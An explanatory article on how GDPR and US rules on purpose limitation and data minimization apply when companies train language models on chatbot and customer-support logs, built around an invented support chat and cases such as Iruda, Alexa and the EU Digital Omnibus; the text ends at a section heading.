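# Data Minimization and Purpose Limitation When Models Are Trained on Customer Conversations

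## What customer conversation logs contain and how they train models

Purpose limitation and data minimization are two principles of data protection law, which governs what organizations may do with information about people. Under purpose limitation, a company that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. Under data minimization, the company may handle only the personal data it needs for that purpose. Personal data is any information about a living person who is or could be identified, including by combining clues.

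Companies commonly train language models, the programs that generate a chatbot's replies, on conversations from their chatbots and customer support. These conversations are useful because developers have already scraped most of the English text on the public web, and because they show what people ask for and where an answer failed them. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, argue that the need for more text gives developers a reason to collect as much as they can from their own customers, which conflicts with both data minimization and purpose limitation.

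### What a log holds

A customer conversation log is the stored record of a person's text or voice exchange with a chatbot or a support agent. Companies that run general chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Google with Gemini, hold consumer chat logs and usually train the models themselves. Support logs come from people who contact a business about an order, a bill or a fault. That business holds them, or the vendor whose software carries the chat or records the call does. A ChatGPT user has an account and a settings page with the company that might train on the conversation, while someone who writes to an airline's support desk has usually never heard of the vendor.

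Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the data Google collects besides typed words: uploaded files, shared screens, voice recordings, the chatbot's replies, device details, general location and information from connected services such as search history. A noise that resembles the wake phrase may make a phone start recording by accident, and Google uses transcripts of those recordings too. Conversations also contain information about people who never joined them, as in Google's example of a user who asks for a summary of an email from a named contact.

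*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) measured how often people disclose personal details in real conversations with commercial GPT models. Identifying details turned up in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of requests to edit code, presumably because people paste in whole letters and files. Software that detects names and numbers missed some sensitive material, including sexual preferences and drug habits. The users had agreed to share their chats for research in return for free access, so ordinary accounts may well hold more personal information. King and colleagues point out that a chat may reveal both that someone has HIV and that the infection came from intravenous drug use, while a form with a box for health status would not show how the person was infected. Support logs probably contain identifiers even more often, since agents ask for them.

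In an invented support chat, Teodora Haskell writes to her broadband company to move an engineer's visit. When the agent asks her to confirm her identity, she types her full name, her email address (teodora.haskell@example.com) and the four-digit code on her account, 7316. She adds that she cannot be home on Thursday because her father has started dialysis. The agent thanks her by name, hopes her father's treatment goes well, offers Monday, and writes that a confirmation is on its way to teodora.haskell@example.com. Her name and email address identify her. The code is useless to a stranger on its own, but with her name it helps someone get into her account. The dialysis is health information, which European law protects more strictly than most data, and it concerns her father, who took no part in the chat.

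### The two principles in the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 2018, contains the most influential wording of both principles. Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and says the data must be "not further processed in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". It treats further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. King and colleagues' short definition is stricter and allows a company to use data only for the purpose for which it was collected. Under the GDPR, a new use also satisfies purpose limitation if it is compatible with the original purpose, and regulators have a test for deciding whether it is.

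Article 5(1)(c) sets out data minimization, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. In the case of Haskell's chat, purpose limitation governs whether the broadband company may use a conversation about an engineer's visit to train a model at all. If that purpose is lawful, data minimization governs how much of the conversation the company may include. A model being trained to rebook visits has no obvious need for 7316 or the dialysis.

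Under the separate storage limitation rule in Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as its purposes require. A company can satisfy one of these rules and break another. If it deletes all transcripts after thirty days but uses them on day ten to train a model for an incompatible purpose, it complies with storage limitation for the log but breaches purpose limitation. If it uses chats only for support but requires a date of birth that no agent needs, it breaches data minimization.

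Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) note in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that the Article 5 principles still apply after a person consents. This matters because much of the practice described below depends on a toggle in a settings menu. The United States has no general federal privacy law, though California's Consumer Privacy Act includes both data minimization and purpose limitation.

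### Storage and selection

King and colleagues made the fullest comparison of what developers disclose about training on chats. They collected the policies that applied in May 2025 to the consumer chatbots of six US companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. They found 28 documents by following links from each main privacy policy and by opening new accounts to see what the sign-up screens and settings linked to. The team coded the texts by hand, using categories drawn mostly from California law and some from the GDPR, and a second member checked each person's coding. The method measures what companies disclose, and a company might do less or more with its chats than its policy allows.

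All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its written policies didn't address training and the researchers relied on a notice inside the chatbot; their comparison table marks Amazon "Not Specified". Business customers' data was typically excluded from training by default. Four of the six companies also appeared to train on children's chats. King and colleagues emphasize defaults because most people never change them, and they criticize OpenAI for labeling its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which makes opting out feel selfish.

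The researchers concluded that every developer seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks, and they singled out Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Only Microsoft listed specific identifiers that it removes from chats before training, such as names, phone numbers and addresses.

Several of these findings have since moved. The table sets the May 2025 position beside the evidence from 2026.

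| Company and chatbot | May 2025, as King and colleagues coded it | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Policies silent; chatbot notice covers model improvement; some chats kept indefinitely | No newer evidence on Nova |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Trained only on chats of users who opted in | New terms since autumn 2025; up to five years' retention where training is on |
| Google (Gemini) | Default training; 18 months' retention, three years after human review | Same periods; 72 hours with the activity setting off |
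| Meta (Meta AI) | Default training; no clear opt-out; no fixed time limit | Default training; rules vary by country |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Default training with an opt-out | Sources disagree on the default |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Default training with an opt-out; some chats kept indefinitely | Default training with an opt-out for new chats |

Anthropic made the largest change. In its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it asked existing users to decide by 8 October 2025 whether it could train on their conversations. Anthropic describes this as users opting in, while King and colleagues count it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) and AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which is based on vendors' pages as of 2 December 2026, both list Claude among the products that train on conversations by default.

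King and colleagues contradict themselves about Google, finding no clear way to opt out in their text but listing one in their table. Under Google's current notice, users who turn off the Keep Activity setting keep future chats out of model training, unless they send feedback. In *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), the anoni.net community reports that the setting was still on by default for adults when it checked Google's help pages on 8 November. The community also found that Gemini's settings do not control whether Google turns chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

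The conflict over Copilot is harder to resolve. Begeek lists it as training by default, and AI Policy Log lists it as not doing so. The trackers may be describing different versions, since Microsoft sells Copilot to both consumers and businesses.

Opt-outs mostly apply to future data and training. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, switching off the toggle keeps *new* conversations out of training. Anthropic also stops using stored chats in future training runs, but according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user's data stays in models already trained and in training already under way. OpenAI and Google both exclude temporary chats from training, but users must choose a temporary chat before they start the conversation.

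Far less is public about support logs. According to AI Policy Log, Intercom's support agent Fin trains by default and Salesforce's Agentforce does not. The choice normally belongs to the business that bought the software. Google's terms for its workplace products, for example, require permission from the "customer" before any training on customer data, and "customer" there means the subscribing organization. If Haskell's broadband company keeps a vendor's default setting, nobody will have asked her whether her conversations can be used for training.

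Other parties may also seek stored logs. OpenAI says The New York Times, which is suing the company, demanded 20 million private ChatGPT conversations to look for attempts to get around its paywall, after earlier demanding 1.4 billion. This is OpenAI's account of its opponent in a lawsuit, but the Times could only demand the conversations because they still existed.

### The people who read the chats

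A person may read a customer's chat before it is used to train a model. Using leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticize the chatbot's replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors see no usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Two weeks later, Cox (2026) reported in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* that contractors also review Copilot users' prompts and uploaded images.

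Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can see a summary of the user's stored memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and roughly where they live. A reviewer judging a personalized answer may need that summary, but it also reveals facts that the user left out of the conversation. Constantin also notes that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, Privacy Filter, the model that strips personal information, can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is short. Such a filter would probably remove Haskell's email address, but it might miss a bare 7316 or her father's dialysis, which looks like a topic of conversation rather than an identifier.

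Anthropic confirmed that it also reviews chats from users who have the training setting on, after removing account identifiers. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers and keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years. This protects users' privacy from reviewers, but it also means that users cannot delete those copies by deleting their activity. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors working on Meta's chatbot in 2025. The contractors described routine access to identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that "we intentionally limit what personal information they see".

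European law makes it hard to argue that chats without names need no disclosure. Constantin cites EDPS v SRB, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies before any transfer and is judged from the company's own position. The duty therefore doesn't depend on whether the contractor could identify who wrote a prompt.

### From transcript to model weights

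Models process text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer one or a few digits. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is one bit when p = 1/2 and about ten bits when p = 1/1,000. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over the whole training set.

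Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model trains on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, with the loss usually counted on every token. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations. OpenAI divides its process into data preparation, pre-training and post-training, which includes fine-tuning. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it confirms that ChatGPT improves by further training on users' conversations. Developers disclose little about how a given chat gets from storage into a training run.

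Haskell's chat could be used for fine-tuning in several ways. The simplest is to train on the unedited transcript, with the support agent's lines in the assistant's role. If a reviewer has written a better reply, it can replace the original; Google says it uses reviewers' suggestions to help its models respond better. Or the chat may supply only a rating, which is used to train a second model to score replies. The chatbot then learns to produce replies that score well.

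When engineers fine-tune directly on transcripts, they usually compute the loss only on the assistant's replies, because they want a model that answers like the agent. A mask assigns zero to every token in the customer's messages and one to every token in a reply, so the loss is the average of −log₂ p over the reply tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. The model isn't trained to predict the customer's words, but it still receives them as context, and they influence how its weights change.

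In the broadband chat, 7316 and the word "dialysis" carry no loss of their own because only Haskell typed them, while her name and email address do because the agent repeated them. The model can predict both fairly well by copying them from her message a few lines earlier, so training pushes it less to memorize them. Where a detail appears in a transcript therefore affects how likely a model is to memorize it.

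Engineers can choose to leave the mask off. If they compute the loss on the whole transcript, or add it to a pretraining corpus, the model is trained to predict the account code along with the rest of the text. Without information about Haskell, a model can do no better than assign equal probability to each of the 10,000 possible codes, which gives a loss of about 13.3 bits. General patterns in language can't reduce that loss, so training can lower it only by storing the code in the model's weights.

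## Whether training is compatible with the purpose of the conversation

Whether the broadband company may train on Haskell's chat depends first on why it collected the chat. If its privacy notice listed training the support bot as a purpose when she wrote in, training is one of the original purposes, and the company needs a legal basis for it, such as her consent. If the notice mentioned only customer service, training is a new use, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR sets out how the company must judge whether it is compatible with the original one.

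Chatbot companies mostly avoid the compatibility test for new chats by listing model improvement as a purpose in their policies, but they face it when they want to use chats that predate those policies. The test probably matters most for support desks, many of which stored years of transcripts before anyone considered training on them.

### The five factors

A company can skip the compatibility test if the person consents to the new use or if a specific law provides for it. Otherwise it must weigh at least five factors: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. The GDPR assigns no weights to these factors and sets no threshold for compatibility. The company makes the assessment itself, and a regulator may disagree with it years later.

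Suppose three companies want to use Haskell's transcript. Her broadband company wants to fine-tune its customer service bot on it. The vendor that supplies the chat software wants to add it to the training data of a general model that it sells to hundreds of businesses. A sister company wants it for a lending tool that predicts, from how people write, who is about to miss a payment.

Training the support bot is closely linked to the purpose of the conversation, because chats about moving visits teach it to move visits. The link is thin for the general model. Support may get better for every client, including Haskell's company, but the same model will also draft contracts and marketing emails. In its 2024 *Generative AI second call for evidence*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treated developing a model and developing an application on top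 of it as separate purposes, even when one company does both. Training the lending tool has no link to an engineer's visit.

Context mostly means the relationship between the person and the company. Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds the person's reasonable expectations. The ICO looks at what the person expected when the processing began, so a notice that the company publishes later doesn't change what Haskell expected. She would probably not be shocked to learn that the company uses support chats to improve support. Companies have warned callers for decades that calls may be recorded for training, though that meant training staff. She doesn't expect the vendor to use her chat, because she doesn't know the vendor exists. She also had little choice about what to reveal, since the agent asked her to confirm her identity before discussing the visit.

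The nature of the data counts against all three plans, because the transcript contains an account code and mentions a father's dialysis. Health information is one of the GDPR's special categories, and Article 9 bans its use unless one of a few exceptions applies. These include explicit consent but not a company's legitimate interest. Passing the compatibility test doesn't lift the ban. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A million unfiltered support chats almost certainly include such items.

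The consequences for Haskell depend on which model is trained. If the support bot memorized her email address, another customer of the same company might see it. The general model could expose the address to the users of every business that buys it, and Haskell would gain little. The lending tool could hurt her without leaking anything, because a bank might turn her down for writing like someone with a sick parent.

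The GDPR lists encryption and pseudonymization, which means replacing identifying details with codes and keeping the key elsewhere, as examples of safeguards. The useful safeguards for training are removing the account code and the mention of dialysis, replacing Haskell's name and email address with invented ones, and letting her refuse before training starts. With those in place, training the support bot is probably compatible with the purpose of the conversation. Training the general model might be compatible if the vendor had told Haskell about it beforehand, which rarely happens. Training the lending tool is incompatible because no safeguard can create a link between a rebooked visit and a credit decision.

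The GDPR's allowance for scientific research offers one way to avoid the compatibility factors. Recital 159 describes research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, so a laboratory studying how people ask for help could rely on the allowance. A broadband company that wants to cut the cost of its support desk has a weak claim to it.

### Consent, opt-out and legitimate interest

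Every use of personal data also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1). For training, the realistic options are consent and legitimate interest. A company can't easily argue that training is necessary to perform its contract with Haskell, since the engineer can come on Monday without any training taking place.

Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and the person must give it by a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. A training toggle that is on by default therefore doesn't obtain consent, however prominently the company displays it. Valid consent to training would satisfy Article 6(1) and remove the need for the compatibility test, which makes it the cleanest route. However, Haskell can't consent on her father's behalf, and this route yields the least data because few people change a default.

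A company that relies on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask people for consent. It must have a lawful interest, the use must be necessary for that interest (the subject of the next section), and the interests of the people concerned must not override it. People then have a right to object under Article 21, but they must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company may refuse if it has compelling grounds. An opt-out switch that requires no reasons gives people more than the law demands, and companies cite it as a safeguard when they weigh the interests. Because the switch is a safeguard under legitimate interest, leaving it unused does not count as consent.

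The balancing exercise and the compatibility test overlap. Expectations, sensitivity, consequences and safeguards matter in both, but only compatibility also depends on the link to the original purpose. A company with a strong interest and good safeguards could therefore pass the balancing exercise and still fail the compatibility test. Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible use also needs its own legal basis. According to recital 50, it needs none beyond the one that covered the collection. In 2013, under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulators required both compatibility and a legal basis for the new use. Because the question is unsettled, a cautious company documents both.

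Courts have accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for some training. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object. The ruling helps a company with support logs only a little, because Meta's users had made their posts public, while Haskell gave her account code to one agent.

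### When the vendor trains its own model

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. While the vendor stores Haskell's chat and runs the bot, it is a processor and may act only on the broadband company's documented instructions. It remains a processor if the company instructs it to fine-tune a separate model for the company's use alone. If the vendor trains a model for its own products, it has chosen the purpose itself, so Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that training.

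The vendor then needs its own legal basis and must tell Haskell, with whom it has never dealt, that it is using her data and why. The ICO concedes that the compatibility assessment may be easier for organizations with a direct relationship with the people concerned. It suggests publicity campaigns, prominent privacy information and anonymization for the others. Haskell is unlikely to notice a campaign by a firm she doesn't know, so in practice the vendor has to rely on anonymization.

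The broadband company also has to justify letting the vendor use the chat for the vendor's own benefit, because that is itself a new use. A contract clause that allows the vendor to "improve its services" settles the matter only between the two businesses, because Haskell didn't sign it. The French regulator, the CNIL, said in 2022 guidance that the client must run the compatibility test for the particular reuse and authorize it in writing, and that a blanket authorization isn't enough. Many vendors train one shared support model on the chats of all their clients. The vendor probably controls the purpose of that model, because no single client decided on it, even though each client gets a better bot and the vendor can present the training as a service to each of them.

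California's regulations instead allow a service provider to use a client's customer data to build or improve the services it provides to that client, but not to perform services for someone else. A vendor that goes further risks losing its status as a service provider. Vendors also face claims under California's older wiretapping law. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called companies such as Verizon and Home Depot sued Google, whose software assisted the support agents. In February 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could count as an outside listener if it was capable of using the calls to train its own models, whether or not it did so. The ruling decided only that the suit could proceed, but it gives vendors a reason to make training on client calls technically impossible rather than just promise not to do it.

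### Iruda, Alexa and the Irish statement

Regulators have rarely ruled on training models with conversations. The closest case involves the South Korean company ScatterLab, which ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. People uploaded their private messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, to learn what they revealed about a relationship. ScatterLab then used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 users, to train Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and made no effort to remove or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses. It also loaded 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda picked its replies, so some users received a stranger's actual words. The most detailed English account is the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

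On 28 April 2021 Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations. ScatterLab defended its use of the data by pointing to login terms that mentioned "New Service Development". The Commission found that users couldn't have foreseen a chatbot from those words, so the clause didn't amount to explicit consent and the company had gone beyond the purpose of collection. The ruling applied Korean law, but its reasoning carries over easily to Europe, where a purpose must be specified and explicit. It would be hard to argue that "improving our services" is much clearer than "New Service Development".

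The Commission also found that ScatterLab had posted its models on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, along with 1,431 messages that revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. The other person in each KakaoTalk conversation may never have installed either app, which would put that person in much the same position as Haskell's father.

Scatter Lab's financial penalties came to about 15 cents per user. Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports a fine of 55.5 million won, a penalty of 47.8 million won, and corrective orders. The litigation has lasted longer than the investigation did. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment by a Seoul district court, now under appeal. The Commission has since shown that it will act against models as well as companies. In January 2025, in a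 case about payment data, it ordered Alipay to destroy a scoring model built on users' information without their consent (PIPC, 2025).

In the United States, the Alexa case addressed training through a rule on how long companies may keep data. The rules under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act let a company keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected the data. In May 2023 the Justice Department, acting for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), filed a complaint alleging that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases when parents asked for deletion. Amazon had justified keeping the recordings partly as a way to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC pointed out that children speak differently from adults, which made the recordings valuable training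 data.

Amazon paid $25 million to settle but denied breaking the law. The settlement bars the company from creating or improving products with recordings that parents have asked it to delete. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote in an accompanying statement that machine learning is no excuse to break the law. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether improving an algorithm can ever justify keeping recordings of a child's voice. The case still shows that an American regulator can limit training without a general purpose-limitation law if a narrower statute ties storage to purpose.

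The most recent episode concerns AI agents, programs that act for a user inside other services such as an email account. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages. The DPC told them this was "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and did not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also committed not to train on special category data. The DPC promised further action where necessary.

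The Data Protection Commission named no companies, imposed no fine and published no legal reasoning, so other companies can't tell which GDPR rules decided the matter. Its emphasis on non-users suggests that it gave great weight to the people who had written to the account holder without knowing that an agent would read their messages. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, which implies that it still tolerates opt-out training on other kinds of data.

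The companies' statement commits them not to train on a friend's email that an agent opens in a user's inbox. But if the user pastes the same email into a chatbot and asks for a translation, the statement doesn't clearly cover it, even though the friend knows just as little about it. People probably do this often, judging by the translation requests that Mireshghallah and colleagues studied. The statement doesn't cover support chats either, though a customer's message about a father's illness is a lot like private correspondence.

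### How tightly to tie training to a purpose

The ICO would keep the existing test and require companies to apply it at every stage, so a developer that reuses a training dataset for a second model has to assess that use separately. The ICO also warns that a purpose as broad as developing a generative AI model will be hard to defend, because nobody can say what data it requires or whose interests it outweighs. It acknowledges that purposes are harder to define early in development than when a company builds a particular application, but asks developers at least to consider what kinds of deployment a model could lead to. These positions come from a consultation paper on the regulator's emerging thinking and are not binding. They are quite workable for Haskell's broadband company, since a support bot has an obvious purpose, but they would require the vendor of a general model to predict uses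 that it hopes are unlimited.

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the purpose for which data was collected should also limit how a model trained on it is used. They are concerned about a gap in the GDPR, which stops applying once data is anonymous. They imagine a hospital that trains a model to detect depression from patients' voices, with the patients' consent and careful anonymization. An insurer could then buy the model and run it on callers to its hotline. The GDPR covers that use, but applicants have little choice except to consent if they want insurance, and the patients have no say in what happens to the model.

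Their remedy would let a company train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone who trains on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. Developers would also have to register a model with a supervisory authority if others could put it to high-risk uses. These duties would apply whether or not a model can itself count as personal data, a question taken up later in connection with deletion.

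Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule improves on the GDPR in the case of the lending tool. Under the GDPR, the sister company could try to anonymize the transcripts and then train freely, but the rule would still prevent this. The rule would allow the support bot, provided that "customer support" counts as the purpose of the chat. It would rule out the general model, because a company can't limit a model sold for any task to the reason people wrote to an airline or a broadband provider. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the rule would encourage research, since patients who trust the limits will share more data. That is plausible for hospitals but much less so for chat logs, which companies collect without needing much trust. The rule also has the weakness that Iruda exposed. Companies will write a broad purpose if they can write it themselves, so the proposal depends on a regulator willing to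 reject vague wording.

The opposite worry is that purpose rules already go too far. D. Reed Freeman Jr., a privacy lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025), argues that language models need an extraordinary amount of data. If a US state let companies use data only for the purpose consumers gave it for, he says, "You can't train." He would rather regulate specific harms, such as misuse in hiring or lending.

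Freeman is right about the rule he describes, but the strictest state laws are looser. Maryland's privacy law, in effect since October 2025, limits collection to what a company needs for a product or service the consumer requested. After collection, the company may also use the data for other purposes that are compatible with those it disclosed, or to which the consumer consents. A rule as strict as Freeman's would end training by default on conversations that people had for other reasons, but developers could still use licensed text and chats from people who agreed. Regulating only harms would cover the lending tool, since it affects credit, but would not cover a general model that memorizes Haskell's email address until someone extracted the address.

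California's rule is closer to the GDPR's than to Freeman's. The Consumer Privacy Act requires a company's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. The state's regulations tie the purpose of collection to what the consumer reasonably expects, which depends on:

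- the relationship between the consumer and the business
- the type, nature and amount of the information
- where the information came from and how the business collected it
- how clear, specific and prominent the company's disclosures were
- how apparent it was to the consumer that vendors or other parties were involved

The last item applies directly to Haskell's case, because nothing in her chat window told her that a vendor was there. The regulations also include an example very close to training. A cloud storage customer reasonably expects the company to use their information to provide storage, and that expectation has a weak link to developing an unrelated facial recognition service. Using information to repair errors in the service the consumer asked for is strongly linked to what the consumer expects. By that standard, using support chats to fix the support bot's mistakes is easy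 to justify, but using them for the lending tool is not. The vendor's general model falls somewhere between the two, as it does in Europe. A California company whose new use fails the test needs the consumer's consent to go ahead.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU law on this question may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment, Article 88c, would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. As of early December 2026, it is not law.

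In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, had come out explicitly against the clause. They did so even though the EU's data protection bodies had supported it in February, on condition that lawmakers added safeguards. The member states later reversed their position, and the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), dated 21 October, announced a common position that brings the clause back as Article 88bis.

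*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the new text would let a company process personal data to develop or run an AI model on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The company would still have to balance that interest against people's own, and the right to object would apply whatever legal basis it used. A narrower exception would allow special categories such as health data in training data only if the company hadn't set out to collect them. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would ease the Article 9 problem with Haskell's chat. A stray mention of dialysis would no longer make the whole log unusable, but a company that noticed it would have to delete or protect it.

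The privacy group noyb argues that the same article presumes the companies' interests prevail, and that its safeguards add nothing because they already apply to any processing. In noyb's *AI*, its founder Max Schrems calls the article a "digital expropriation of Europeans". Cornelißen has the better case on the wording, since legitimate interest under Article 6 contains the balancing test and the Council didn't remove it. noyb's concern is more plausible in practice, because a company that can point to an article naming AI will start the balancing with an advantage. The right to object may also offer little protection, because, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out, there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model after training.

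Supporters mainly value the certainty the clause would bring. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, counts it as one of three genuine gains in the package because it confirms that companies can train at scale without consent. That would settle the question of legal basis, but compatibility is a separate requirement. A company with ten-year-old support chats would still need to explain how training on them fits the purpose for which customers wrote them. noyb fears that this distinction will not hold, and expects the clause to open even decades-old chat data to training.

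The Council still has to negotiate the law with the Commission and the European Parliament, and Parliament has yet to agree on a position. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps there still far apart in early October. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, described the package as still under discussion in Parliament on 17 November. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Until the three institutions agree on a text, a company that wants to train on old support chats in Europe has to pass the current compatibility test.

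## How much conversation data a training purpose makes necessary

Even if the broadband company has shown that training its support bot is compatible with the reason Haskell contacted it, data minimization still limits how many conversations the company may use and how much of each one. Both limits depend on how the company words its purpose.

If the purpose is to "improve our models", almost any transcript qualifies, because a language model can learn something from almost any text. Haskell's chat, for example, shows how people mix a family worry into a scheduling request and how agents calm them down. To train a model to classify billing questions, the company needs a customer's opening message and a label marking it as billing or not. Haskell's chat is useful for that only as an example of a message that isn't about a bill, and one sentence of it would be enough, without her name, her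 email address, the code 7316 or the mention of dialysis.

Vague purposes are also unlawful in themselves. Biega and Finck, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, note that in 2013 the EU's data protection regulators considered "improving user experience" too general. In 2014 the Dutch regulator ordered Google to change its practices, arguing that "the provision of the Google service" was not specific enough. Biega and Finck doubt that requiring specific purposes achieves much, because a company can comply by wording its purpose more carefully. For example, a video service that writes "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely pass.

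Under data minimization, a precise purpose limits the data a company can justify using. Once a video service has named recommendations as its purpose, a regulator can ask what viewers' complaints to customer service have to do with them. A broadband company that writes "train the support bot to rebook engineer visits" likewise loses its argument for using chats about bills.

Maryland's rule ties collection to the service the customer requested, so a company can't collect more by disclosing a broader purpose. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025) lists 16 other states that limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company discloses. Haskell requested a new date for an engineer's visit. Under Maryland's rule, the company could ask for her account code to verify her identity, but it couldn't have the agent gather extra training data by asking how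 her household uses the internet.

For sensitive data, the law limits processing as well as collection. A company may process such data only if the requested service strictly requires it. Training on health details that customers mention in passing would fail that test. The father's dialysis is an odd case because he requested no service. Read literally, the law might forbid the company to store what Haskell volunteered about him, but no support desk could comply with that while people type freely. A regulator could probably expect the company, at most, to delete the remark before any further use.

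### Fewer conversations or less in each one

Companies that promise to use less data may mean quite different things. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed the techniques that reduce data in machine learning, including many that engineers developed to save money or computing time. (The title is computer science shorthand for a systematization of knowledge.) They sort the techniques by what happens to the records:

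- Horizontal minimization removes whole records, so the company trains on fewer conversations.
- Vertical minimization keeps the record but reduces what is in it, by dropping a detail, making it coarser or altering it.
- Transformative minimization turns records into a form that people can't read, such as lists of numbers.

If the broadband company picks 50,000 chats at random from a million, Haskell's has a one in twenty chance of selection. If it is selected, the whole chat goes in, including the code and the dialysis. Staab and colleagues point out that horizontal minimization in general lowers the risk across the population but leaves the individual exposed. Vertical minimization would delete 7316, turn "Thursday" into "a weekday" and give Haskell an invented name. Her chat would stay in the training set with much less in it that points to her. A company that reports only how many transcripts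 it used therefore leaves out how much personal detail it kept in each one.

The timing of minimization also matters. Staab and colleagues ask who could get hold of the data at each point between the customer and the finished model. If the company stores everything and cleans a copy for training, the cleaning protects Haskell from people who steal the copy or question the model, but not from a thief who gets into the raw log or an employee who reads it. If she had logged in before the chat opened, the agent wouldn't have needed her code and no log would contain it. Staab and colleagues even treat later corrections as failed attempts at minimization, since somebody may already have seen the data. That is severe, but it's a useful reminder that data is easiest to minimize at the chat window.

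Horizontal and vertical minimization can also affect other protections differently. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a model, needs more records to reach a given accuracy, so it conflicts with horizontal minimization. Vertical minimization helps it, because irrelevant details make private training harder.

### When the learning curve flattens

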